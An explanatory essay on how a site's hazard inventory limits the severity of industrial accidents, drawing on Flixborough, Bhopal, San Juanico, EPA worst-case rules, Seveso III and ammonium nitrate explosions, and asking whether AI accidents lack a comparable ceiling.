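# Hazard inventory as a limit on industrial accident severity, and whether software and AI have one

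## Hazard inventory and the limits it sets on an accident

Hazard inventory is the amount of energy, toxic substance or radioactivity at a site that could do harm. Safety engineers care about it because it limits how severe an accident can be. A tank of chlorine, for example, cannot leak more chlorine than it holds. Severity is the harm one event does, usually measured in deaths, and the ceiling is the greatest severity an event of a given kind could have. Engineers can work out a rough ceiling for a refinery or a reactor in advance, but there is no agreed way to do this for a software failure, or for an accident with an AI system that people can copy and connect to other machines. Whether such systems lack a comparable ceiling is an open question, and the answer affects any forecast that treats AI accidents as a kind of industrial accident.

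### Flixborough, 1974

On Saturday 1 June 1974 a cloud of vapour exploded at the Nypro chemical works near Flixborough, a village in Lincolnshire, England. The explosion killed 28 people and damaged 1,821 houses. The works made an ingredient of nylon, and one step of the process bubbled air through cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, at 155°C and under pressure. Two months earlier the staff had removed a cracked reactor from a chain of six and bridged the gap with a pipe 20 inches in diameter. The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. When the pipe gave way, the cyclohexane was about 75 degrees above its normal boiling point. It flashed into vapour, and the cloud ignited within a minute. The official Court of Inquiry, in the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), put the force of the blast at 15 to 45 tons of TNT.

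The explosion at the Flixborough works came from the hot, pressurised cyclohexane circulating in the process. Ralph King, a chemical engineer who worked for Nypro's consultants during the inquiry, put that stock at about 145 tonnes in Process Engineering's *FLIXBOROUGH 25 years on* (2000). The storage tanks held another 330,000 gallons, or nearly 1,200 tonnes. Together with the naphtha, benzene and other fuels stored there, this was about fifty times what the site's licences allowed, but the Department of Employment inquiry found that the storage had no effect on the disaster.

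Estimates of how much escaped differ widely. ARIA, a French government database of industrial accidents, gives 40 to 60 tonnes. Turney, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, gives 10 to 15 tonnes. King estimated that the entire contents of the five remaining reactors escaped. The explosion destroyed the control room's records, so a firm figure is now unlikely. The release fraction, the share of the inventory that escapes, therefore depends on which estimate is used and which stock it is divided by. ARIA's range is 28 to 41 percent of the process stock but 3 to 5 percent of the stock in the tanks.

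Seventy-two people were on site, according to *Flixborough*, an entry in the French engineering encyclopaedia Techniques de l'Ingénieur. Eighteen of the dead were in the control room, which was close to the reactors, and nobody there escaped. The main office block was empty. Fields surrounded the works, and no one outside the fence died. The entry suggests that a weekday explosion could have killed up to 500 people. At Saturday's death rate, that would require almost 1,300 people within range, so 500 looks more like an upper limit than a forecast.

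The process held a lot of cyclohexane because it was inefficient. The liquid leaving the reactors was still about 94 percent cyclohexane, which the plant distilled off and recycled. Trevor Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, wrote that the raw material got a series of "free rides". Murphy and Ackroyd (2024), in *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, argue that a smaller inventory, a temperature below the boiling point or a more distant control room would each have made the consequences much less severe. It is hard to dispute that each would have helped, but how much a smaller inventory would have helped depends on the tonnage, which is disputed. A process that held 30 tonnes could not have released the 40 tonnes that ARIA reports, but if Turney's estimate of 10 to 15 tonnes is right, it could still have produced the same explosion.

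### Injury as a transfer of energy

Injury researchers outside chemical engineering had already reached a similar idea. In 1961, the American psychologist James Gibson argued that a living body can be injured only by an exchange of energy, whether mechanical, thermal, chemical, electrical or radiant. On this view, a car crash, a scald and an electric shock are the same kind of event, and the useful facts about each are how much energy there was and how it reached the body.

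William Haddon, a physician who had run the US government's first road-safety agency, turned the idea into a plan of action in *On the Escape of Tigers* (Haddon, 2000), an essay first published in 1970. The essay lists ten strategies, roughly in the order in which harm unfolds. The first is never to amass the energy, for example by not making gunpowder. The second is to amass less of it, as with a lower diving board or a slower car. The third is to prevent its release. Later strategies slow the release, keep people away from it, put a barrier in between, strengthen whatever it hits, and treat the injured. Haddon added, as a rule of thumb, that the more energy there is relative to what people can withstand, the earlier in the list the countermeasure has to come.

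Poisons don't fit the scheme perfectly. Chlorine harms people by reacting with their lungs, so Gibson's claim holds only if that reaction counts as a transfer of chemical energy. The reasoning about quantity applies either way, because a site holds a finite amount of poison, just as it holds a finite amount of fuel.

### "What you don't have, can't leak"

Kletz, who worked on safety at the British chemical company ICI, made the same argument to his own industry in a 1977 lecture, published the next year as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Plant designers at the time took the hazards of a process as given and added equipment to control them. Kletz asked whether the plant needed so much dangerous material. In a passage Dennis Hendershot quotes in the engineering magazine CEP (2012), he complained that designers accepted whatever inventory the design called for without consciously considering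 its size. He did not want to ban large inventories, and he accepted that many would prove unavoidable.

The approach became known as inherently safer design. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American engineering body, divides it into four strategies: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

Minimising means holding less of a hazardous substance. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, describes the ideal as a stock so small that releasing all of it would do no significant damage. One European company that stored many tons of phosgene, a poison gas it used as an ingredient, replaced the storage with a unit that makes phosgene on demand and feeds it straight into the next process. Substituting means using something less dangerous, such as a solid chlorinating agent instead of cylinders of chlorine gas at a public pool. Moderating means using the same substance in a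 milder form. For example, switching from pure ammonia to a 28 percent solution in water cut the distance a hazardous cloud could travel by a factor of up to ten. Simplifying means removing complexity that can lead to mistakes or leaks. Murphy and Ackroyd give the example of a plant built vertically, where gravity feeds the vessels and there is no pump to fail.

Minimising, substituting and moderating can all lower the ceiling on an accident. Simplifying mostly lowers the odds of having one.

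A change that reduces one hazard can increase another. In the 1930s chlorofluorocarbons replaced refrigerants that were toxic or flammable, but decades later they turned out to damage the environment. Some makers of home refrigerators have since gone back to a flammable gas, isobutane, but their machines hold little of it to burn, in some cases only 120 grams.

All four strategies aim to remove or shrink a hazard rather than control it. Kletz used fire to illustrate the difference. A water spray is an active control, so someone or something has to turn it on, and the valve may stick. Fire insulation is passive and works without being turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can take it down and forget to put it back. A material that does not burn is inherently safer because it leaves nothing to control.

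The distinction between inherent and passive safety matters for the limit on an accident's severity, because a control leaves the hazard inventory in place and the worst case is the one in which the control fails. It may not matter for everyday design, and Hendershot, in CEP, says it makes no difference which label applies to a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction, if the design is a good one. But if such a reactor fails, its strength can make the accident worse. In 2007 a runaway reaction at T2 Laboratories in Florida burst a vessel rated to 600 pounds per square inch, in an explosion equivalent to 1,400 pounds of TNT, and killed four people. Murphy and Ackroyd point out that a vessel that had vented or broken at a lower pressure would have released less energy.

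Controls often work. In 2008 an explosion and fire at an insecticide plant in West Virginia killed two people close to a tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that leaked in the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India. The plant's risk assessment had foreseen a nearby explosion, and a blast shield and water cannons protected the tank, but it still held the chemical, so the worst-case accident remained possible.

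### An identity for severity

A short piece of bookkeeping shows where the limits come from:

severity = inventory × release fraction × people exposed per unit released × chance that an exposed person dies

The number of deaths can be written as S = I × f × e × d, where I is the inventory, f is the fraction released, e is the number of people exposed per tonne released, and d is the fraction of those people who die. For Flixborough, I is 145 tonnes. Using ARIA's middle figure of 50 tonnes released and counting everyone on site as exposed gives f = 0.34, e = 1.44 people per tonne and d = 0.39. The product is necessarily the actual toll of 28 deaths, because e and d are calculated from the headcount and the death toll. The identity predicts nothing by itself, but it separates the quantities that a designer can change.

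It also yields two ceilings on severity. The release fraction f cannot exceed 1, so severity cannot exceed I × e × d, with e and d at their worst plausible values. This is the inventory ceiling. The product I × f × e is the exposed population, the number of people within range when the harm occurs. Since d cannot exceed 1 either, severity cannot exceed that number, which is the population ceiling. The lower of the two ceilings limits how severe an accident can be.

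Suppose the whole 145 tonnes had escaped at Flixborough and killed at the same rate per tonne. The identity gives 81 deaths, more than the 72 people on site. With nobody dying in the fields beyond, the population ceiling would have bound first. The sum is crude, because deaths do not rise in proportion to tonnes. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy, so tripling the release only about doubles the area affected. Each extra tonne reaches fewer new people than the last. (Regulators' worst-case rules, accordingly, turn a quantity into a distance and not into a death toll.)

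Building the Flixborough works among fields lowered the population ceiling but not the inventory ceiling, which a more efficient reaction would have lowered. A typical accident can fall far below either ceiling. Burning fifty tonnes of cyclohexane releases roughly as much heat as exploding 500 tons of TNT, but the Flixborough blast was equivalent to only 15 to 45 tons.

### From industrial accidents to AI

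A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate for a new case. King counted at least seven cyclohexane plants that followed the same Dutch design. In 1975, someone estimating the chance of a second Flixborough could have used those seven, which were close matches but too few to provide much data, or all chemical plants, which provided plenty of data but mostly from plants unlike Flixborough. The forecaster takes the range of severities from the class as well as the frequency. If every past case involved a finite stock, the worst case on record reflects that limit, and so will the forecast, whether or not the new case has the same limit.

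The argument also relies on the idea of a power-law tail. In many disaster records, huge events are rare, but much less rare than they would be under a bell curve. Under a power law, the chance that an event exceeds size x falls, above some threshold, in proportion to x to the power minus alpha, where alpha is called the tail exponent. Events more than ten times as large are a hundred times rarer if alpha is 2, but only ten times rarer if alpha is 1. When alpha is 1, the few largest events together do as much harm as the many small ones. When alpha is 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite, so in practice the recorded average keeps climbing as new disasters are added. Explosions at a single plant cannot follow a power law to unlimited sizes, because the plant holds a limited amount of fuel. Statisticians call a power law with a fixed maximum truncated.

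The argument about AI then runs in four steps.

1. The severity of an industrial accident has a ceiling.
2. The ceiling comes from the hazard inventory.
3. Software, including AI systems, may have no hazard inventory.
4. If it has none, the record of industrial accidents may understate the worst case for AI.

Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the next. The ceiling on industrial accidents might be physically real but so high that the record shows no trace of it, in which case it is of little use to a forecaster. The size of the exposed population might limit severity more than the stock does, and a software failure can also reach only a finite number of people. A program contains no cyclohexane, but it may have access to valves, payment systems or power lines, and one could count the hazards in those systems as the program's inventory. The identity assumes that the amount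 released is a share of the initial stock. That assumption fails for a biological virus, which multiplies after release, and it fits poorly with a fault that spreads from one power line to the next.

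## Calculating the worst case from a chemical inventory

In 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that requires any site with more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances to calculate a worst case from the chemicals it holds. Section 68.25 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the calculation, and EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) explains the method. The facility assumes that a release happens and calculates how far the harm would reach. It does not have to explain what could cause the release or how likely it is.

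### A toxic gas, step by step

The facility first finds the largest quantity it holds in any single vessel or pipe, not the total across all of them. It may take written procedures into account, so if the operating manual limits a tank to half full, the facility counts half a tank. This weakens the method as an upper limit, because staff can ignore a procedure, just as the Flixborough works exceeded its licences.

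The facility then calculates the release rate. For a toxic gas, it assumes that the whole quantity escapes at ground level in ten minutes, so a tank with 30 tonnes of chlorine would release 50 kilograms a second. It may allow for a passive barrier, such as a building around the tank, but not for an active one, such as a water spray. For a toxic liquid, it assumes that the liquid spills and spreads at once into a pool one centimetre deep, or fills the dike around the tank, and the release rate is the rate at which the pool evaporates.

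For the worst case, EPA assumes a wind of 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, and "F stability", a condition typical of clear nights, when the air hardly mixes. In these conditions, a cloud of gas drifts slowly and stays concentrated.

Finally, the facility looks up the distance at which the concentration falls to the toxic endpoint. EPA sets this endpoint for each substance at a level below which a short exposure should not cause serious injury. For chlorine it is 0.0087 milligrams per litre of air, or about 3 parts per million. EPA has separate tables for open country and for built-up areas, where buildings and trees stir the air and dilute the gas sooner. The facility then draws a circle with that distance as its radius and estimates how many people live inside it. This estimate overstates how many people would be exposed, because the wind would carry the cloud in only one direction.

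EPA expects the method to overestimate the distance in most cases, but it accepts that a real release could be worse if the process is very hot or highly pressurised, or if the weather is unusual. The tables run to 25 miles, but EPA calls the results beyond about 6 to 10 miles very coarse, because there are almost no experiments or accidents to compare them with. It urges communities not to base emergency plans on these longer distances.

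The ten-minute assumption drew criticism before the rule was final. In *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program*, Marx and Cornwell (1996) compared three ammonia tanks of different sizes with identical three-inch outlets. If the outlet pipe breaks, ammonia escapes at 93 kilograms a second whatever the size of the tank. They sized the middle tank to empty in exactly ten minutes, which works out at about 56 tonnes. For a tank half that size, EPA's method gives about 47 kilograms a second, half the true flow, so the hazard distance comes out too short. For a tank twice the size of the middle one, it gives 186 kilograms a second, more than the outlet could let through.

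Of Marx and Cornwell's two criticisms, understatement is the more serious because the rule is meant to give a worst case. Their criticism that the rule overstates assumes that only the pipe can break. A vessel can also burst, as the reactor at T2 Laboratories did, and then even ten minutes is too long to assume for the release. EPA first proposed assuming an instantaneous release but changed this after criticism.

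They found a larger problem in the simple model of a drifting plume that EPA was using at the time. Switching from average weather to calm, stable weather increased the distances about a hundredfold in that model, but about threefold in a more detailed one. Marx and Cornwell were offering a modified version of the more detailed model and suggested that facilities could hire consultants with such models, so they had an interest in the result. But the gap is too wide to be explained by that interest. EPA's later guidance has separate tables for gases heavier than air, and specific ones for ammonia, chlorine and sulphur dioxide that give less extreme distances than the general tables.

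### Explosions and the cube root

For a flammable substance, the facility assumes that everything in the largest vessel turns into a cloud of vapour and detonates. The endpoint is an overpressure of 1 pound per square inch (psi), meaning a blast wave that briefly raises the air pressure by that amount. It is enough to shatter windows and damage houses, and so to injure people with glass and debris. EPA's formula for the distance is:

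D = 17 × (0.1 × W × HC / HC_TNT)^(1/3)

D is the distance in metres at which the overpressure has fallen to 1 psi, W is the mass of fuel in kilograms, HC is the heat a kilogram of the fuel gives off when it burns, and HC_TNT is the heat a kilogram of TNT gives off when it explodes, which EPA sets at 4,680 kilojoules. The factor of 0.1 is the yield, the fraction of the fuel's energy assumed to go into the blast. The bracketed term is therefore the mass of TNT that would make an equal explosion, and multiplying its cube root by 17 gives D.

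If a tank holds 50,000 kilograms of propane, the US Environmental Protection Agency's worst-case method assumes that 10% of it, or 5,000 kilograms, contributes to the explosion. Propane's heat of combustion is about 46,300 kilojoules per kilogram, 9.9 times TNT's figure, so the explosion is equivalent to 49,500 kilograms of TNT. The distance in metres at which the blast's overpressure falls to 1 psi is 17 times the cube root of that mass, or about 620 metres.

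The Flixborough explosion provides a rough check on the formula. For the 145 tonnes of cyclohexane in the process, the formula gives a blast equivalent to about 135 tons of TNT and puts the 1 psi line at about 870 metres. The Court of Inquiry estimated the actual explosion at 15 to 45 tons, which would put the line at roughly 420 to 600 metres. The calculated worst case therefore exceeded the real explosion, as it should. Some damage could still occur beyond the calculated line, because windows break at pressures well below 1 psi.

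The cube root arises because a blast wave spreads its energy through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. An explosion therefore needs eight times the energy to reach twice as far. Four hundred tonnes of propane would reach about 1,250 metres, twice as far as 50 tonnes. The area within that distance grows with the square of the distance, or W^(2/3), so it quadruples from 1.2 to 4.9 square kilometres. If people live evenly across the area, the number exposed also quadruples.

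This means that splitting a large tank into smaller ones can increase the total area at risk. Suppose a company replaces one 50-tonne tank with eight tanks of 6.25 tonnes. Each new tank has a hazard radius of about 310 metres and a hazard area of 0.3 square kilometres, a quarter of the original. If only one tank can explode at a time, the worst single explosion is much smaller. But if the company spreads the tanks so far apart that their circles don't overlap, the total area at risk is eight quarters of the original, or twice as large, which puts more people within reach of an explosion. There are also eight tanks that can fail instead of one.

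If the company instead puts the eight tanks side by side, the total area stays small, but a fire at one can set off the rest. The company would get the lower figure under EPA's rule either way, because the calculation uses only the largest vessel.

A steady plume of toxic gas dilutes mainly sideways and upwards, so its reach grows roughly with the square root of the release rate, and faster in very stable air. On the square-root rule, gas from a stock eight times as large reaches 2.8 times as far, and the circle within its reach has eight times the area. Cutting a stock of toxic gas therefore shrinks the danger zone more than the same proportional cut in a stock of fuel.

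### Tanks that set each other off

In EPA's answers to common questions, two tanks joined by a closed valve count as separate, and only the larger goes into the calculation. EPA's *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels* says a facility need not consider how releases from several vessels could compound one another. EPA's *Worst-case release from smaller process with larger distance to endpoint* makes an exception to reporting the largest vessel when a smaller one is hotter, under higher pressure or closer to the fence, since its release may reach further.

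The single-vessel rule leaves out accidents that spread from one tank to others, as happened at San Juan Ixhuatepec (San Juanico), on the edge of Mexico City. Early on 19 November 1984, a pipe broke at a liquefied petroleum gas terminal owned by the state oil company Pemex. The terminal's six spherical and 48 cylindrical tanks held about 11,000 cubic metres of liquefied gas, or roughly 6,000 tonnes. The leaking gas reached a flame and ignited, and the fire heated the tanks nearby. As a tank heats up, the pressure inside rises and the steel weakens, until the tank bursts and the liquid flashes into a fireball. Engineers call this a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion, or BLEVE. Each one damaged more tanks, and the explosions went on for over an hour. About 500 people died, by most counts, and thousands suffered burns.

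The largest spheres could hold 2,400 cubic metres each, or about 1,200 tonnes when nearly full. A calculation using EPA's method, which did not exist at the time, would have included only one of them and left out about four fifths of the gas on site. The worst-case distance would have been about 1.8 kilometres, compared with 3.1 kilometres if the whole stock had detonated at once.

Even so, the shorter distance would have been long enough. Most of the people who died lived in the crowded streets within a few hundred metres of the tanks. The tanks burst one after another, and a series of blasts does not reach as far as a single blast with the same total energy. But later blasts can hit the same streets again and kill people whom the first fireball missed. San Juanico therefore shows that the single-vessel rule can understate the amount released, and perhaps the number of deaths, but not that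 it understates the distance. Leaving out the other tanks would matter more with toxic gas, because tanks that leak together feed a single, denser cloud.

EPA considered changing the rule in 2014, when it issued a request for comments that the process-safety company Primatech summarises in *EPA RFI*. EPA asked whether a warehouse with many small containers stacked together should count all of them, or some group of them, as one release. It also asked about neighbouring plants connected by a pipeline. At the time, EPA thought the existing rule gave a reasonable estimate in most cases. The single-vessel definition was still in place in April 2026, when EPA last updated its answer on multiple vessels.

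### Adding up a whole site

The European Union's Seveso III Directive, adopted in 2012, regulates industrial sites by the total quantity of dangerous substances they hold. It is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released a toxic cloud in 1976. The directive sets two thresholds for each substance. A site above the lower threshold must have a policy for preventing major accidents, and a site above the upper one must also produce a detailed safety report and emergency plans. The thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 50 and 200 tonnes for ammonia.

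A site with several substances can be dangerous even if each one is below its threshold, so the directive has a summation rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance, q, by its threshold, Q, and adds the results:

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + … ≥ 1

If the sum is 1 or more, the site counts as over the threshold. A site with 8 tonnes of chlorine and 15 tonnes of ammonia is below the lower threshold for each, but 8/10 plus 15/50 is 1.1, so the lower-tier duties apply. Against the upper thresholds the sum is only about 0.4. The operator calculates a separate sum for health hazards, for fire and explosion, and for hazards to the environment, so a poison and a fuel are not usually added together.

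Dividing each quantity by its threshold puts different substances on a common scale, so 10 tonnes of chlorine count as much as 50 tonnes of ammonia. The scale is crude, and the sum determines only which duties apply. It does not measure how far a release would travel, and a site that scores 4 is not necessarily four times as dangerous as one that scores 1.

Seveso III covers two hazards that a count of what is in a site's tanks would miss. The first is an accident that spreads from one stock to another. Regulators must identify groups of sites close enough for an accident at one to cause or worsen an accident at another, which is called a domino effect. Within a site, an operator can leave out a stock of up to 2 percent of its threshold, but only if it is somewhere that could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. The second hazard is dangerous substances that could foreseeably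 form when a process gets out of control. The plant near Seveso had no stock of dioxin, the poison that made the accident notorious, but an overheated reactor produced it. Hazard inventory therefore has to include the substances that the chemicals on site could form, which are harder to identify than those in the tanks.

### Bhopal and Institute

Two weeks after San Juanico, on the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held about 41 tonnes, roughly 270 times the upper threshold of 150 kilograms that Seveso III now sets for the substance. How the water got in is still disputed. The water reacted with the methyl isocyanate, the tank heated up, and the pressure forced vapour out through a vent. The tank's refrigeration was off, and the flare tower meant to burn escaping gas was out of service.

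Union Carbide's investigators estimated that about 25 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped, along with about 12 tonnes of reaction products. Many accounts put the release at about 40 tonnes. Between 60 percent and nearly all of the tank's contents therefore escaped, a higher fraction than any estimate for the process stock at Flixborough except King's. The amount in the tank still limited the release, and another 20 tonnes or so in the plant's other tanks did not escape.

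That limit did little to determine the death toll at Bhopal. The state government of Madhya Pradesh has confirmed 3,787 deaths. Estimates that include later deaths from injuries run to 15,000 or more, and some campaigners put the figure at about 25,000. If 40 tonnes escaped, even the lowest figure means about 95 deaths per tonne released. At Flixborough, there was about half a death per tonne, based on ARIA's middle estimate of 50 tonnes. Bhopal was so much worse because the substance was far more poisonous and because people lived right up to the fence and were asleep. A forecaster who knew the exact tonnage could still have been wrong about the number of deaths by a factor of more than a hundred.

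The weather at Bhopal, with a light wind and stable night air, was close to what EPA now assumes, but the release mechanism was different. Methyl isocyanate is a liquid at ordinary temperatures, so a facility following EPA's rule would model a spill that evaporates from a pool. At Bhopal, a reaction inside the tank boiled the liquid off, and the standard calculation does not require a facility to account for a reaction that heats the tank.

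The Bhopal disaster prompted the US Congress to pass a law in 1986 that requires facilities to report the hazardous chemicals they store and release (American Industrial Hygiene Association, *EPA Revises Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting Regulations*, 2026). Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, by then owned by Bayer CropScience, still held a stock of methyl isocyanate when an explosion occurred there in 2008. Bayer announced in 2009 that it would cut the stock by 80 percent, and in 2011 it gave up producing the chemical there.

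Under the square-root rule, the 80 percent cut would have reduced the reach of a toxic cloud by about 55 percent if the largest tank had shrunk in proportion. Ending production removed the hazard. Both steps came a quarter of a century after Bhopal, even though methyl isocyanate was only an intermediate in making a pesticide, the kind of stock that Kletz had asked designers to justify.

The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a study of the Institute plant, makes the general case for reducing chemical inventories. It argues that all safety measures can make the worst accident less likely, but that inherently safer design can also guarantee "an absolute upper bound" on what leaves the site, and a lower one than conventional controls can offer. The report defines the worst case as the release of the entire chemical inventory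 in the worst weather, which is a stricter test than EPA's, which assumes a release from a single vessel.

### The rule in 2026

EPA's accident rules have changed direction with each recent administration. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), the agency added requirements in 2017, most of which never took effect, then withdrew or weakened some of them in 2019 and restored many in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to undo much of the 2024 version.

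EPA's 2026 proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, does not list the worst-case calculation among its changes. Its main target is a requirement that many refineries and chemical plants study safer technologies and alternatives, including whether they could hold less of a dangerous substance. EPA would keep the requirement only for certain newly built processes. It argues that the 2024 rules burden facilities without specific data showing that they reduce accidents, and that it can concentrate on sites with a record of accidents. But a plant's accident record is a poor guide to its worst case, because a large stock has the same inventory ceiling whether or not the plant has had accidents.

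The law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), reported in August that the proposal had drawn about 31,000 comments and was still under review, with a final rule expected late in the year. EPA estimates that the proposal would save industry more than $230 million a year. The 2024 requirements remain law until a final rule replaces them, and several are due to take effect in May 2027, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. If EPA adopts the proposal as it stands, an existing refinery will still have to calculate how far a release from its largest tank could reach, but will no longer have to study whether it needs a tank that large.

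## Ammonium nitrate explosions: quantity stored and people killed

Ammonium nitrate is a granular salt that farmers spread as fertiliser and mining companies use to make explosives. Factories, ports and farm depots store it in bulk, and several of these stocks have exploded over the past century. The substance was much the same each time, but the amounts ranged from tens of tonnes to thousands, so these accidents are a fair test of how well the amount stored predicts the number of deaths.

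### Why only part of a stock may explode

Ammonium nitrate contains both a fuel and the oxygen to burn it. Moderate heat usually breaks it down into nitrous oxide and steam without an explosion. A strong shock or a fierce fire can set off a detonation, a wave of reaction that travels through the material faster than sound. The wave can die out partway through a heap, and the blast then scatters the unreacted material.

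Ammonium nitrate is also weaker than TNT. The engineering consultancy Exponent puts the yield of past accidental explosions at 0.1 to 0.4 times that of the same mass of TNT, so a stock of 1,000 tonnes has typically produced a blast equal to 100 to 400 tonnes of TNT. The strength of the blast alone does not show how much exploded, because 500 tonnes does the same damage as 1,000 tonnes that releases half as much energy per tonne.

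### Six disasters

The last column of the table divides deaths by the tonnes stored, because the amount that exploded is uncertain in most cases.

| Explosion | Tonnes stored | Tonnes thought to have exploded | Blast, in tonnes of TNT | Deaths | Deaths per tonne stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppau, Germany, 1921 | 4,500 | about 450 (doubtful) | 1,000 (doubtful) | about 565 | 0.13 |
| Texas City, US, 1947 | 2,100 (first ship) | 2,100 | 210–840 (calculated) | at least 581 | 0.28 |
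| Toulouse, France, 2001 | 300 | up to 300 | 20–40 | 31 | 0.10 |
| West, Texas, US, 2013 | 36–54 | 27 | 7–9 (weakly sourced) | 15 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Tianjin, China, 2015 | 800 | up to 800 | about 450 | 173 | 0.22 |
| Beirut, Lebanon, 2020 | 2,750 | 552–2,750 | 500–1,100 | about 218 | 0.08 |

The Oppau explosion happened when workers at the plant used dynamite to loosen a caked mixture of ammonium nitrate and ammonium sulphate, as they had done thousands of times before. The usual figures for the explosion cannot all be right. According to most accounts, only a tenth of the heap, or 450 tonnes, exploded, while Reuters' *How powerful was the Beirut blast?* gives the force as 1,000 tons of TNT. But at Exponent's highest yield, 450 tonnes of the mixture would equal only 180 tonnes of TNT, so either much more of the heap exploded or the blast was much smaller.

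The amount that exploded in Beirut is also uncertain, despite far better evidence. National Geographic's *The deadly history of ammonium nitrate* (2020) gives early estimates of the blast as 400 to 3,000 tons of TNT. Engineers at the University of Sheffield then tracked the shock wave in 16 videos and estimated 500 to 1,100 tonnes, according to The Engineer. At a yield of 0.4, that would take 1,250 to 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, or from just under half the stock to all of it. The FBI estimated that only 552 tonnes exploded. That would require a yield of at least 0.9, more than twice the top of Exponent's range, so the FBI's figure looks too low. If it is right, much of the stock may have left the warehouse before the fire, which would make the recorded inventory several times the real one.

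The width of the crater at Beirut does not establish how large the explosion was, because the estimate depends on how wet the ground was. Waterlogged ground implies a yield of about 1,400 tons of TNT, while dry ground implies more than the whole stock could have produced even if it were as powerful as TNT, ton for ton.

The amount that exploded is clearest for the farm depot at West, Texas, where the US Chemical Safety Board (2016) put it at about 30 US tons, or 27 tonnes. Valve Magazine gives the stockpile as 40 to 60 US tons, with more in a railcar waiting to be unloaded. Counting the railcar's contents would lower the deaths per tonne.

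The Tianjin warehouse held more than 11,000 tonnes of hazardous goods, of which only about 800 tonnes were ammonium nitrate. The Chinese government's inquiry estimated that the explosions were together equivalent to about 450 tonnes of TNT, and other chemicals probably supplied some of that. The Toulouse blast was weak for a stock of 300 tonnes, equivalent to only 0.07 to 0.13 tonnes of TNT per tonne of ammonium nitrate, assuming all of it exploded. The Texas City blast figure is the cargo of the *Grandcamp*, the first ship to explode, multiplied by Exponent's range of yields.

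### Deaths per tonne

Safety engineers call the number of deaths per tonne the mortality index. Najjar's doctoral thesis, *Using historic accident data to estimate the potential fatalities* (2007), traces it to wartime attempts to measure the effect of bombing raids on Germany. The British safety specialist V. C. Marshall applied it to chemicals in 1977 and included it in his book *Major Chemical Hazards* (1987). *Mortality Index*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), divides deaths by the material or energy released, which gives higher figures than dividing by the tonnes stored. At West, the index is 0.55 deaths per tonne that exploded.

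The number of deaths per tonne depends heavily on circumstances. Marshall's *Quantification as a Means of Control of Toxic Hazards* (1982) gives about 0.3 deaths per tonne for chlorine in industrial accidents, nearly all of them among employees. In the German gas attack at Ypres in April 1915, 166 tonnes of chlorine killed about 5,000 soldiers, or 30 per tonne, about a hundred times the industrial figure. The troops had no protection and no warning, and Marshall notes that everything favoured high casualties. Even so, the attackers released roughly 100,000 fatal doses for every soldier killed.

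Marshall found that the index did not change with the size of the release for poisonous gases, but for explosions it falls as the quantity grows. If people are spread evenly around the site, cube-root scaling predicts that the index halves each time the quantity rises eightfold.

Najjar tested the relationship on 101 fires and explosions, mostly of hydrocarbons such as propane. The thesis grouped them into twelve size bands, calculated the average for each, and fitted this curve, where MI is the mortality index and m is the mass in tonnes:

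MI = 2.22 × m^(−0.68)

Multiplying both sides by m gives the number of deaths, 2.22 × m^0.32. On this curve, a hundred times as much material kills only about 4.4 times as many people. The index falls faster than cube-root scaling predicts. Najjar suggests this is because small accidents tend to go unreported unless somebody dies, which makes small quantities look deadlier than they are.

The curve fits the twelve averages closely, but averaging hides most of the variation. Across individual accidents, the rank correlation between mass and deaths was only 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the larger quantity always kills more people. Najjar reports that Vílchez and colleagues had earlier applied Marshall's relationships to 352 explosions and found little predictive value. They attributed this to differences in population density and to databases that often list a different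 amount from the one that exploded.

For the stocks at Texas City and Beirut, Najjar's curve predicts 26 and 28 deaths. The real tolls were about 22 and 8 times higher. The comparison is a little unfair because the curve describes average accidents, mostly involving other substances. Najjar also tried leaving out the four accidents that had killed more than 100 people, partly on the ground that nobody today would tolerate a hazardous plant in such a crowded place. Leaving out the worst cases as outdated leads a forecaster to underestimate later disasters such as Tianjin and Beirut, which came 8 and 13 years afterward.

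The quantity stored predicts deaths less well than the six disasters in the table suggest. In the table, explosions of larger stocks generally killed more people, and deaths per tonne vary only about fivefold. But these explosions are well known because they killed many people. In 2014 a truck carrying about 50 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, roughly what the depot in West, Texas held, caught fire and exploded on a remote road in Queensland, Australia, without killing anyone.

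### Distance, warning and fire crews

The pressure from an explosion mostly kills only people who are very close to it. Withers and Lees, in *The Assessment of Major Hazards*, estimate that half the people exposed to a large explosion die at about 60 psi, sixty times the pressure that shatters windows. Further away, damaged buildings cause the deaths. Withers and Lees cite a study of 14 industrial accidents with detonations, which killed 34 people. Blast pressure killed one of them by throwing the victim through the air, and the other 33 were standing where flying fragments or heat would have killed them anyway. Withers and Lees warn that explosions of the same energy can differ widely in casualties, so a model can estimate only the average.

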